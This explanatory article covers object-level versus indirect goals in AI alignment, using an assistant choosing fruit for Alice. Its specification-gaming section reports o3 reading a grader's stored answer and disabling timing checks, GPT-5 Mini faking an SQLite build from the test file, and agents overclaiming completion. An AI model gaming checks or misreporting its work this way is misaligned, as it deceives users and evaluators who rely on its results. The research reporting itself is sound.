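# Object-level and indirect goals for AI systems

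## What separates the two kinds of goal

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that are a good idea to run. In this field, an object-level goal describes the events that a system should bring about, while an indirect goal gives the system a method for finding out which events those are. For example, "Give Alice the apple" is an object-level goal, while "Give Alice what she wants" is an indirect goal because the system has to learn something about Alice before it can tell whether to give her an apple.

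The two kinds of goal can produce the same behaviour for a long time. If Alice wants an apple every afternoon, an assistant with either goal will bring her one, and an observer could not tell the two assistants apart. On the day she wants a pear, the assistant with the indirect goal brings a pear, provided it has noticed the change, while the assistant with the object-level goal still brings an apple.

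Suppose the assistant is a household robot that can bring Alice an apple or a pear but not both, and that Alice wants exactly one of them. Based on what it knows so far, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to her wanting the apple and 0.3 to her wanting the pear. Suppose also that the fruit she wants is worth 10 and the other is worth 0.

### The definition and its three tests

Arbital, a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, defines an object-level goal in *Object-level vs. indirect goals* as one that involves no indirection, that needs no further computation or observation to be complete, and that the agent (any system that chooses actions for the sake of their results) evaluates directly on events or things in its model of the universe. Arbital's index *By Editor* credits the page to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and LessWrong's *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*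 dates the site's alignment articles to about 2015 to 2017.

The Arbital page's central example of an indirect goal is an instruction to observe Alice, model what she wants, and then do that. This gives a method for sorting events into good and bad without specifying whether apples are good. (It also leaves open whether "what she wants" means what she wanted when she spoke or what she wants when the fruit arrives, which is a separate difficulty.) The page's object-level goals all specify directly what counts as good: eat apples, win a chess game, advance a pawn to the eighth row in order to win a chess game, or maximise human happiness for some fixed definition of happiness.

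Maximising happiness can be an object-level goal, even though happiness is a state of mind, people disagree about what it consists in, and a decent definition might run to many pages. Once somebody has fixed the definition, the agent can keep applying it even after everyone else has decided that it was a bad one. "Maximise whatever people would call happiness if they thought about it carefully" would be an indirect goal. Neither the length of a goal nor its subject determines its type. "Make Alice smile" is about a person, but it is still object-level if what counts as a smile is fixed.

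The completeness condition concerns what an agent still needs before it has a standard for scoring outcomes, not what it needs to achieve the goal. Almost every goal takes observation and computation to achieve. A chess program has to see the board and search many positions, and the assistant has to find the apple. But the chess program's goal is complete even when the program cannot find a way to win, because the definition of checkmate stays the same throughout the game. An assistant told to give Alice what she wants has an incomplete goal. It could know where every piece of fruit in the house is and predict the result of each action without error, and still not know which result was better.

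What such an assistant lacks is an observation. Arbital gives a second example of the same lack, this time from machine learning. An agent receives sensory data, some of it labelled as positive instances and some as negative, and has to work out a compact category that covers whatever caused the positive data and leaves out whatever caused the negative. The utility of an outcome is then the number of events that fall into the category. Somebody who knows the whole induction algorithm, line by line, does not yet know what this agent will want, because the labels decide that. Show the algorithm photographs of apples labelled positive and it may end up with a goal about apples, or about red things, or round ones. (How well a system can learn a want from data is a large question of its own.)

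A goal can also be incomplete when there is nothing left to observe. Suppose Alice leaves the assistant a note asking it to bring the apple if the thousandth decimal digit of pi is odd, and the pear if it is even. The assistant needs no further observations, but until it works out the digit, it has no more reason to prefer the apple than the pear. A much larger example, from Arbital, is a framework that tells the agent to compute an average of what all superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human being) will want, weighted by a prior distribution over how such systems originate, and then to do that. An agent might be able to carry this out without another observation, but it would still face an enormous calculation before it knew how to value eating an apple.

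Missing observations and missing computations should be distinguished when judging a goal because they call for different remedies. An assistant that lacks an observation should look at Alice or ask her. An assistant that lacks a computation has to work out the answer, and asking Alice won't help unless she happens to know it. Everyday requests usually involve both. If Alice says her tooth hurts, for example, the assistant still has to work out whether hard fruit would suit her.

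The remaining condition, direct evaluation, concerns how the agent arrives at a score. The agent's model is its internal picture of what exists and what will happen. To evaluate "give Alice the apple", the assistant only checks whether the apple ends up with Alice in its model. To evaluate "give Alice what she wants", it must first use the model to work out what she wants, build an evaluator from the result, and then apply that evaluator to the possible deliveries. Direct evaluation can still be inaccurate, because the agent can only score its model of the world. If the assistant mistakes a wax apple for a real one, it will give full marks to delivering the wax apple.

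### The same difference in notation

Let *o* stand for an outcome, here the fruit that Alice receives. A utility function *U* gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An object-level goal is a utility function that depends only on the outcome, *U*(*o*). For "give Alice the apple", *U*(apple) = 10 and *U*(pear) = 0, whatever Alice feels about it.

An indirect goal, *U*(*o*; *w*), needs a second argument *w*, which is a fact about the world. In this case, *w* is which fruit Alice wants. The assistant cannot score an outcome without a value for *w*. While it is unsure of that value, it can calculate the expected value of each delivery by weighting the possible scores by their probabilities and adding them up.

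| | Alice wants the apple (0.7) | Alice wants the pear (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the apple | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Bring the pear | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Alice's want is a fact about the world, so mathematically it can be folded into the outcome, giving one fixed function over pairs such as "apple delivered, apple wanted". The middle columns of the table are exactly such a function. Somebody trained in decision theory may therefore object that the semicolon is mere bookkeeping and that the folded version is an object-level goal. The definition's three tests do not clearly settle whether it is, since "Alice has the fruit she wants" can pass for a kind of event. But if the want is part of the outcome, talking Alice into wanting the apple is as good a way to score 10 as finding out that she already wanted it. Keeping *w* on its own side of the semicolon records the intention that Alice's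 want selects the standard and is not something for the assistant to arrange, though the notation alone does not make a system respect that intention.

The notation also assumes that a table of numbers can represent Alice's wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies this assumption as part of a "preferentist" approach. One thesis of that approach is that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The assumption does little harm in an example with two fruits and one afternoon. It is a much bigger claim when applied to all of a person's wants, and the convenience of *U*(*o*; *w*) is not evidence for it.

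### Preference frameworks and meta-utility functions

Until *w* is known, the assistant has two candidate utility functions, so the phrase "its utility function" is slightly imprecise. The broader term is "preference framework", which Arbital's *Preference framework* defines as a fixed algorithm that determines what an agent prefers among final outcomes, and that may update those preferences or change them in other ways. For example, the procedure "Find out which fruit Alice wants, then score deliveries by that" is the same on Monday and Friday, though its ranking of apples and pears may have reversed in between.

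The page's own example is a design called utility indifference, in which an agent goes from one utility function, *U*<sub>X</sub>, to another, *U*<sub>Y</sub>, depending on whether someone has pressed a switch. Calling the whole arrangement a preference framework avoids a premature commitment. It leaves open whether the agent as a whole satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the requirements of consistency under which a set of preferences amounts to maximising the expected value of a single utility function. (Wider still is "decision algorithm", which does not even presuppose that the agent works by preferring some outcomes to others.)

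A meta-utility function is a kind of preference framework. Yudkowsky's *Meta-utility function* describes it as several simple utility functions composed into a more complicated structure, which might be used for an agent that optimises different functions depending on a switch, or for one that learns a "correct" function from data. The fruit example needs two simple functions. *U*<sub>apple</sub> gives 10 to the apple and 0 to the pear, and *U*<sub>pear</sub> does the reverse. A fact about the world determines which one applies. That fact could be the position of a switch on the kitchen counter or, if there is no switch, Alice's own preference, which the assistant has to infer from evidence.

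A learning agent ordinarily uses its inputs to learn facts about the world, but Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes a proposal by Dewey (2011) to let such an agent learn moral facts from them too. If Alice said she was sick of apples, the assistant would learn something about Alice and also something about which deliveries are good. *Proper value learning through indifference* uses "meta-utility function" for a current utility function together with a collection of constant terms, which compensate the agent, in utility, for what it would expect to lose when its function changes. Here, the term means a framework in which the correct utility function depends on a fact about the world.

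Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* uses the term "moral uncertainty" for an agent's uncertainty about the fact that determines how much something is worth, even when the question isn't a moral one. In its example, eating cake is worth €8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a motive to study political history, though it will never be completely certain of the answer. As the example shows, the fact that determines a thing's value doesn't need a natural connection to that thing. The framework's designer chooses the connection, and "what Alice wants" is one of very many facts that could serve as *w*.

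The agent is looking for the ideal target of its meta-utility function, which Yudkowsky, in *Ideal target*, defines as the value that the underlying utility function takes in the actual world, or its expected value given all the evidence the agent could get. If chocolate is worth €8 when the sky is blue and €5 when it is not, the ideal target for chocolate is €8, because the sky is blue. Suppose that Alice in fact wants the pear. The ideal target is then 10 for the pear and 0 for the apple, even though the assistant still assigns a probability of 0.7 to her wanting the apple. Bringing the apple is the better choice on the assistant's evidence, with an expected value of 7, but its actual value is 0.

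An indirect goal leads to different behavior from an object-level goal only if the system has some way to learn about *w*. Arbital gives the example of a fair quantum coin that someone flips inside a sealed box and then destroys. The agent's true utility function is *U*<sub>1</sub> if the coin came up heads and *U*<sub>2</sub> if it came up tails. An agent that sees no possible way of ever finding out the result will behave from then on as if it had one constant utility function, 0.5·*U*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5·*U*<sub>2</sub>. In the fruit example, the same sum is 0.7·*U*<sub>apple</sub> + 0.3·*U*<sub>pear</sub>, which gives 7 to the apple and 3 to the pear. An assistant with no means of learning what Alice wants would therefore bring the apple every time, just like an assistant with an object-level goal that scored apples at 7 and pears at 3.

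### Terminal and instrumental goals

People often confuse this distinction with the one between terminal and instrumental goals, and Arbital warns against doing so. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves some other goal. Both object-level and indirect goals can be terminal or instrumental.

| | Object-level | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminal** | Eat apples | Serve Alice's wants for their own sake |
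| **Instrumental** | Advance a pawn in order to win the game | Serve an employer's wants in order to be paid |

The rows differ in why the agent has the goal, and the columns differ in whether the goal already settles which events are good. A chess player who pushes a pawn towards the eighth rank cares about the pawn only because of the game, but the goal "pawn on the eighth rank" is fully specified. The employee has to find out what her employer wants, and she may do so with great care, but she will stop when her wages stop. A system's effort to work out what its user wants therefore does not by itself show which row the system belongs in.

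*distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise draws two separate distinctions. The first is between terminal utility functions, which describe ultimate values, and proximal ones, which describe preferences over specific actions or states. The second is between functions that an agent computes all at once in advance and functions that it computes on demand. This second distinction is close to the one between the table's columns, but not identical. A chess program may score positions only as they come up and still have a fully object-level goal, because its scoring rule was complete from the start.

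The line between the rows may be less sharp than the table suggests. *managed vs unmanaged agency* argues that "terminal" and "instrumental" describe the underlying structure poorly. On its account, a process that cannot do something directly starts a subordinate process to do it, and generally does badly if it leaves the subordinate unmanaged. How closely the parent manages the subordinate varies along a spectrum, with something like two clusters. The employee who began for the wages and has come to care about the work would sit somewhere in the middle. This doesn't change where she falls in the columns, because she still has to find out what her employer wants.

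## Choosing how direct the goal should be

Whoever instructs the household robot can write "give Alice the apple", "give Alice what she wants", or something between the two. One advantage of naming the apple is that other people can check the result, since even someone who has never met Alice can see whether she got the apple.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, uses two terms from systems engineering. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation means ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs ("did I build the right system?"). An object-level goal makes verification easy but does not help with validation, since the apple can arrive as specified even when asking for it was a mistake. With "give Alice what she wants",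 the inspector cannot verify the delivery without first finding out what Alice wants, which the assistant may have got wrong.

Outside checks matter because systems are poor judges of their own work. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on large language models claim to have completed their tasks 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the official evaluators pass them. In most such systems, the same model acts, evaluates the outcome and declares the job finished. The paper proposes letting an agent request completion, but counting the task as complete only when evidence from qualified outside sources supports it. Such evidence is much easier to get when the standard for success doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation of what the user wants.

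An object-level goal also covers a limited subject. An assistant that scores only the delivery of the apple has no reason to take an interest in Alice's diet or her friends. But the goal limits only what counts as success, so even a modest goal needs separate limits on how the system may pursue it. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about superintelligent AI, one reader recalls Bostrom's warning that even the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could lead an AI to fill the universe with computing equipment.

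Finally, the assistant doesn't need a model of a person. It has to recognise Alice and an apple, but it doesn't have to predict her moods or keep a record of what she says, so it is simpler to build and has fewer ways to fail.

### Literal fulfilment and specification gaming

In literal fulfilment, the result fits the words of a goal but not what the speaker wanted. King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and makes no exception for food and drink, so they turn to gold too. In Goethe's poem, the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water without saying when to stop. He cannot remember the word that stops it, and the house floods. "Give Alice the apple" lacks exceptions, as Midas's wish did, so it still applies when the apple is mouldy or Alice has just had a tooth out.

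In specification gaming, the system finds a way to score well that the goal's author did not intend. This can happen even when the author has overlooked nothing obvious, because a capable system can search for loopholes that no person would have thought to close.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents a clear case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. A scoring program compared the output with a known correct answer and timed the run. The code o3 wrote searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off the synchronisation that the scorer needed to time the run accurately, so the kernel appeared almost infinitely fast.

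When asked afterwards whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, so the failure did not come from ignorance of what the user wanted. METR also added instructions to solve the task as intended or not to cheat, but these had almost no effect. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with real research, o3 still gamed it in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR notes that the scenario was probably recognisable as contrived.

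How often this happened varied greatly by task. An earlier version of o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's task suites, and more than 43 times that share on another, RE-Bench. The model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made it easier to exploit, though METR says harder tasks or different supporting software could also explain the difference. If visibility is the cause, making an object-level goal easy for everyone to check has a drawback, because the system being tested can read the test too.

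Later models behave in similar ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduced eight settings in which a model can score highly through unintended actions, five of which did not involve coding. Every model tested exploited its specification at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, and training in reasoning by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for outputs that score well) substantially raised the rate. Measures applied while the model was working reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. In one transcript from *SysAdmin* (2026), GPT-5 Mini could not compile the database program SQLite, so it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers.

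Writing an indirect goal such as "do what the user intends" in an instruction does not guarantee that the system will have that goal. For example, o3 could report what the user wanted but did not act on that knowledge.

### What an indirect goal adds

An indirect goal covers conditions that nobody listed. Quanta Magazine uses self-driving cars to illustrate how hard it is to list them all. If you ask people what they want from such a car, they will say it should avoid collisions, but a very cautious car drives too slowly and brakes so often that it makes its passengers sick. Dorsa Sadigh, a specialist in human-robot interaction at Stanford, described getting stuck behind a car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in advance, or even know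 what the right ones are.

A list of rules can grow quickly. If ten yes-or-no conditions affect which fruit Alice should get, there are 1,024 possible situations, and with twenty conditions there are more than a million. Most conditions don't interact, so a sensible author would write a few exceptions instead of a million rules, but would still have to think of each exception beforehand. The goal "what Alice wants" already accounts for the sore tooth, the mouldy apple and later changes in her tastes, because all of these affect what she wants.

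An indirect goal may also be far shorter than a full statement of the values it points to. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument in terms of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Write *K*(*x*) for that length, *V* for everything a person values, *M* for an indirect goal, and *E* for the evidence available about the person. If a computer can work out *V* from *M* and *E* together, then, give or take a small term,

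*K*(*V*) ≤ *K*(*M*) + *K*(*E*).

*V* can therefore be very long while *M* is short, provided that the detail is in *E*. The designer has to write only *M*, because the rest is already in the world, in Alice's behaviour and in her head. Similarly, someone can ask a courier to deliver to "everyone in Alice's address book" without listing the recipients.

The inequality doesn't show that anybody can find a suitable *M*. According to Arbital, it is plausible that a short one exists, but as of 2017 every formal proposal had been immediately refuted. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the AI control problem. A short definition in English can hide the difficulty. Arbital's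 *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good the writer would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection", but most of the difficulty is in specifying what "idealized" means.

Such sentences are more usable now than they were in 2012, because a language model trained on a great deal of human writing has already learned something about what people mean by them. The short instruction then relies on everything the model learned in training, including what it learned wrongly.

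### Direct specification and indirect normativity

Bostrom considers a larger version of the same choice, in which designers must settle all the values of a superintelligence. Under direct specification, they work out what the system should value and program those values in, as rules or a formula for judging consequences. Under indirect normativity, they give the system a procedure for determining its own standards.

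Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are the standard example of direct specification. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Danaher (2014) points out in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* that a superintelligent robot might obey this law most safely by putting everybody into an artificial coma. A better definition of "harm" would rule out the comas, but Danaher doubts that the definition would ever stop needing fixes, since people who draft human laws have never anticipated every application either.

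The reading-group post expresses less certainty, since stories about comas and paperclips show only that a few people thinking briefly do not produce a watertight specification. They are weak evidence of what a thousand researchers could do in ten years. Pessimists reply that value is fragile, so a specification with one small error may be almost worthless, like a phone number with one wrong digit. The case against direct specification depends heavily on how fragile value is, which remains controversial.

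Bostrom argues for indirect normativity on the grounds that people may not know what they truly want or what is morally right, and could delegate some of the thinking to a system that does it better (quoted in a reader's chapter notes, *Superintelligence*, 2020). A popular candidate for the procedure is to have the AI achieve what people would have wished for after long and hard thought. Coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known version. Danaher objects that a slightly wrong procedure could be devastating if the machine that carries it out is far more powerful than everyone else. Small mistakes are therefore a danger whether a designer specifies values directly or specifies a procedure for finding them, though a designer may have fewer places to make a mistake in a short procedure than in a long list of values.

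Designers could motivate an AI either to carry out the procedure or to satisfy the goals that the procedure would produce, as the reader who recalled the paperclip warning notes, citing a footnote of Bostrom's. The second seems better, because an assistant that valued modelling Alice for its own sake might keep modelling her when it already knew that she wanted the pear.

Bostrom's pair does not exactly match object-level and indirect goals. His terms describe where a system's final values come from, while an indirect goal can be merely instrumental, as it is for the employee who works for her wages.

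Designers can also combine direct specification with Bostrom's "domesticity", which confines a system to a small range of situations and actions. This makes the goal easier to specify because the designer has fewer trade-offs to settle. For example, "Give Alice the apple" is a much safer order for a robot that can only reach the fruit bowl.

### When a reading of Alice is accurate enough

The fruit example allows a rough comparison of direct and indirect goals. Always bringing the apple is worth 7 on average, and reading Alice perfectly is worth 10. An indirect goal can therefore gain at most 3 per delivery, and it does better than always bringing the apple only if misreading Alice loses less than 3 on average.

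If the worst result of a misreading were the wrong fruit, worth 0, the answer would be generous. But a system that acts on its own account of what somebody wants can do more than bring the wrong fruit. Suppose Alice mentions that she is sick of apples, and the assistant cuts down her apple tree. Let *q* be the probability of a misreading, and let each one cost 100. The expected value of the indirect goal is then

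10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10 − 110*q*.

This is greater than 7 only when *q* is below 3/110, or about 2.7%. For a loss of *C*, the limit on *q* is 3/(10 + *C*).

| Cost of a misreading | Limit on *q* | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the wrong fruit) | 3/10 | 30% |
| 100 | 3/110 | about 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 3/1,010 | about 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 3/10,010 | about 0.03% |

The table shows why a system with wider powers needs a more accurate reading of what Alice meant. An assistant that can also hire contractors and spend her savings can do far more damage with the same mistake, while the right piece of fruit is still worth only 10. This holds only if the possible damage grows faster than the possible benefit. If wider powers multiplied every number in the example by ten, the limit would stay at 2.7%.

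Showing that a system meets the limit is also hard. After *n* independent deliveries without an error, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Supporting a limit of 2.7% would take about 110 flawless deliveries, and supporting 0.3% would take about 1,010, or nearly three years at one delivery each afternoon. Even that record would be little evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of request.

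The calculation also simplifies by treating every misreading as equally harmful, though most would probably be trivial. The result depends on how predictable Alice is. If she wanted the apple 95% of the time, always bringing it would be worth 9.5, and with the harm of a misreading set at 100, the limit on *q* would fall to about 0.45%. The calculation also assumes the assistant can't ask before acting, which could catch some misreadings but would take some of Alice's time.

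The most doubtful assumption is that the object-level goal never does damage. Suppose that fulfilling it literally goes badly wrong with probability *r*, with the same loss of 100 points. The value of the object-level goal drops from 7 to 7 − 107*r*, and when *r* is 1%, the limit on *q* rises to 3.7%. If the loss from either kind of failure is 1,000 points, the limit is 1.3%, and as the loss grows, the limit approaches *r*, or 1%. At very high stakes, the 3 points gained from better fruit hardly matter, and the better goal is the one that fails less often. A powerful system therefore needs a very accurate reading of Alice mainly when there is a safe object-level goal to use instead.

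### How well people state direct goals

To estimate *r*, a designer has to know how often people misstate goals they fully understand. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with people who were mostly new to AI. They compared two formats, both object-level in the sense used here. In the first, participants listed the facts that should be true at the end. In the second, participants filled in a reward function, a grid of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts held.

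The main study had 30 participants. Fifteen watched videos and wrote an objective that would produce the behaviour they saw. The videos showed blocks on a table, a robot moving a suitcase, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. The other fifteen read an objective and chose which of three videos matched it. Everybody used both formats, in varying order. Rani and colleagues expected the lists of facts to be easier to get right.

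| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an objective, main study | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Writing, with videos that marked facts becoming false (5 people) | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Writing, with scores for states only (15 people, suitcase task only) | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour from an objective | 93.3% | 91.1% |

Goals scored low mostly because participants listed facts that were true during the video but false at the end, such as the robot holding the suitcase. They described the procedure instead of the result, and so asked for a final state that the robot could not reach. Clearer videos removed most of these errors, although with only five participants, the difference between 73.3% and 66.7% is one answer out of fifteen.

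Participants still preferred goals, and 86.7% of those who wrote objectives found goals easier to specify. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated the workload at 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. Rewards also took them about 1.8 times as long to write. Which format they found easier was therefore a poor predictor of which one they got right.

These error rates are not estimates of *r*. An impossible goal is only a nuisance, because it leaves the robot unable to finish. Underspecification is more worrying. It occurs when the desired behaviour is optimal but so is some other behaviour that the author did not have in mind, and 8.9% of the reward functions in the main study had this fault. The tasks were also deterministic and had only six or seven facts each, few enough for a participant to go through all of them, so the study is weak evidence about goals for a whole household. It also had no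 indirect format, so it did not test whether people would do better by asking for "what Alice wants".

### The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

Designers can choose goals that fall between the literal apple and a full theory of Alice. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks these options by how much the system models its user. It describes a Task AGI, a generally intelligent system that carries out particular tasks, and its main example is an instruction to cure a patient's cancer.

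At the bottom, the system doesn't understand human intentions. It may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, because no one has told it that the patient's survival matters. People have to examine every side effect of every plan and veto the bad plans.

The next level is "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike". At this level, the system has a general notion of human health and knows that people usually care about it. Its plan is more likely to include sealing the blood vessels cut during surgery, so the user needs fewer rounds of questions before approving the plan.

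At "Do What You Know I Understood", the system also models what people believe, and reports any difference between what they expect to happen and what it predicts. Arbital doesn't continue the cancer example here, but if a surgeon approved a plan without realising that it would leave the patient unable to speak, the system would mention this before starting.

"Do What I Know I Mean" requires a psychological model that predicts users' behavior and so gives information about their preferences. A system at this level could read a lot of online writing and infer that someone who asks for a cure probably wants the patient to be healthier, for the patient's own sake.

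At the next level, "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", the system notices when knowing more might change the user's mind. Arbital recommends that it should normally warn the user rather than act on the instruction it thinks the user would have given. If Alice asks for the pear without knowing that it came from a tree sprayed that morning, the assistant should tell her about the spray rather than silently bring the apple. The top level is extrapolated volition, where the system does what it thinks people would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as it is.

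A designer can let a system use its understanding of the user to interpret instructions without giving it all the freedom that might go with that understanding. *SpecAlign* (2026), a study of training language models to follow written specifications, includes a behaviour rule that the model should consider both the literal wording of a request and the intent behind it. Another rule forbids the model to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply.

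Arbital lists several risks of moving up the hierarchy. A system that originates plans from its own model of what people mean has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. The danger may be smaller if the model only flags problems in plans that came from a simpler process. An accurate model of human psychology would also help a system deceive its programmers if something else had gone wrong. A sufficiently detailed model might itself be a mind that the system could mistreat. Near the top of the hierarchy, even consulting the user could do harm, because the system might show her an argument or image that changes her mind improperly. Even if the system worked safely, instantly fulfilling every wish might be bad for the user's character.

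The remaining risk, which Arbital calls the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", is that users stop checking a system that is usually right and miss the rare occasion when it is very wrong. Suppose an assistant reads Alice correctly 99% of the time. If a misreading is worth −100, the indirect goal is worth 8.9, comfortably more than the apple. If a misreading is worth −1,000, the indirect goal is worth −0.1, and Alice would be better off with no assistant. Checking each plan would protect her, but about 99 in 100 checks would find nothing wrong, so she would be tempted to stop. Arbital contrasts 99% with 99.999999%, or one error in a hundred million. Alice could not record enough deliveries in her lifetime to show that the assistant had reached that level.

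## Deciding which of Alice's wants count

To count how often an assistant misreads Alice, someone must first decide what a correct reading would be. The fruit example makes this easy because Alice wants only one thing. Real people often want incompatible things at once, and the goal "give Alice what she wants" does not specify which of those wants the assistant should serve.

### A particular apple or any apple

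Part of the trouble is an ambiguity in the verb "want", which the philosopher W. V. Quine described in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). Somebody who wants a sloop may want a particular one, or she may just want to have a sloop, with no particular one in mind. Philosophers now usually call the first reading de re, meaning that it concerns a particular thing, and the second de dicto, meaning that it concerns whatever fits a description. Alice wants an apple de re if only a particular apple will do, perhaps the one from her own tree, and de dicto if any apple will satisfy her.

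The ambiguity comes back in the assistant's own goal. Let *W*₀(*x*) mean that Alice wants *x* when she gives the instruction, let *W*₁(*x*) mean that she wants *x* when the assistant acts, and let *G*[…] mean "the assistant's goal is that …". The two readings are then:

- De re: there is an *x* such that *W*₀(*x*) and *G*[Alice gets *x*].
- De dicto: *G*[there is an *x* such that *W*₁(*x*) and Alice gets *x*].

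In the de re version, Alice's want is outside the brackets and only determines which fruit goes into the goal. If she wanted the apple at noon, the assistant's utility function *U*(*o*; *w*) becomes *U*(*o*; apple), which is *U*<sub>apple</sub>(*o*), the object-level goal "give Alice the apple". The assistant may still need to find out what she wanted at noon, but nothing she does after noon changes the goal.

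Suppose the assistant will make its delivery at four o'clock. It knows that Alice wanted the apple at noon, and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she will want the pear by four. On the de re reading, the apple scores 10 even if she has changed her mind, so checking with her at four is worth nothing. On the de dicto reading, bringing the apple without checking is worth 7 on average and checking first is worth 10, so the check is worth 3. Someone who wants an assistant that keeps up with Alice's wants could therefore state the goal in correct English and still get an assistant that ignores changes in them.

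The de re reading is sometimes right. An executor should deliver what the dead person's will specified, and someone who asks a friend to hide their cigarettes wants the friend to keep them hidden even if they later ask for one. The de dicto reading also risks giving the assistant a reason to change Alice's tastes, which it would not have if the want it served were fixed in the past.

### Now, later or on looking back

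A de dicto goal usually refers to what Alice wants when the assistant acts, but a designer could also make it refer to what she will be glad of afterwards. Suppose Alice would score a biscuit 10 and the pear 4 at four o'clock, but looking back the next morning would score the biscuit 2 and the pear 9. If the assistant weights her four o'clock scores by *p* and her morning scores by 1 − *p*, the biscuit gets 2 + 8*p* and the pear gets 9 − 5*p*. The biscuit scores higher when *p* is above 7/13, or about 54%.

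Alice's scores don't supply a value for *p*. Asking her for one doesn't fully solve the problem, since she may give a different answer at four than at breakfast. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises this difficulty for any attempt to add up the preferences of a person's successive "time-slices", and also notes that such sums ignore what makes her one person rather than a series of separate moments.

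It matters why Alice's wants change. If she stops wanting the pear because she has learned that somebody sprayed the tree, her later want rests on better information, and the assistant should follow it. But people's tastes also drift, and people sometimes change them on purpose, as when they practise an art until they can appreciate it. The later want is then different but no better informed. People also adapt to what they can get, so if Alice has gone years without decent fruit, she may look back and say she is content. Her contentment would be poor evidence that the assistant had served her well.

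Alice's wants differ in how deeply she holds them, as well as in when she has them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and warns that a system aligned to a snapshot may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. For example, people adopt diets because they expect to crave other foods later, so it would be odd for the assistant to treat a craving as new information about what Alice wants. Where she has made no such commitment and the stakes are low, as with a piece of fruit, her present want is a sensible default.

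### Six meanings of "what she wants"

Even at a single moment, "what Alice wants" can refer to several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel compares six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values.

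They differ in the following case. Alice is hungry and asks the assistant for the apple in the bowl, but she hasn't noticed that it is wax. There is a real apple in the fridge, but she has recently developed an allergy to apples. The assistant knows this from a test result that arrived this morning, and Alice does not. Her diet allows only fruit between meals. She endorses the diet whenever she thinks about it, though most afternoons she eats biscuits. The kitchen also contains some soup, and a pear that belongs to Ben, who shares the house.

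| Reading | What the assistant goes by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Her words | Brings the wax apple |
| Intention | What she meant by them, which was something to eat | Brings the real apple |
| Revealed preference | What she usually does when hungry | Brings the biscuits |
| Informed preference | What she would ask for if she knew about the wax and the allergy | Brings the pear |
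| Interest | What is objectively best for her | Brings the soup, as the most nourishing |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, according to Alice or her society | Asks Ben whether she can have the pear |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Alice surely doesn't intend to make herself ill, so a generous reading of her intention would rule out the real apple too. Gabriel counts autonomy as part of well-being, along with things like health, nutrition and social relationships. An assistant that gave autonomy enough weight might decide that keeping to her chosen diet was in Alice's interest, and leave the soup alone.

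Hardly anybody defends following Alice's instructions literally, which goes wrong as Midas's wish did. Following her intentions is much better, though Gabriel notes that this may require a complete model of human language and the culture behind it. But intentions can be misinformed or malicious, and people cannot continuously direct a system that works much faster than they do.

Revealed preferences have the attraction that the data exist, since Alice is always choosing something. The biscuits show what is wrong with them. Her behaviour doesn't reveal whether the habit is something she wants or something she is trying to stop. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give a more serious example, that of somebody who puts career before relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Behaviour also covers only the situations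 people have actually faced, so it is a poor guide to emergencies. (Working back from behaviour to a preference is hard in any case.)

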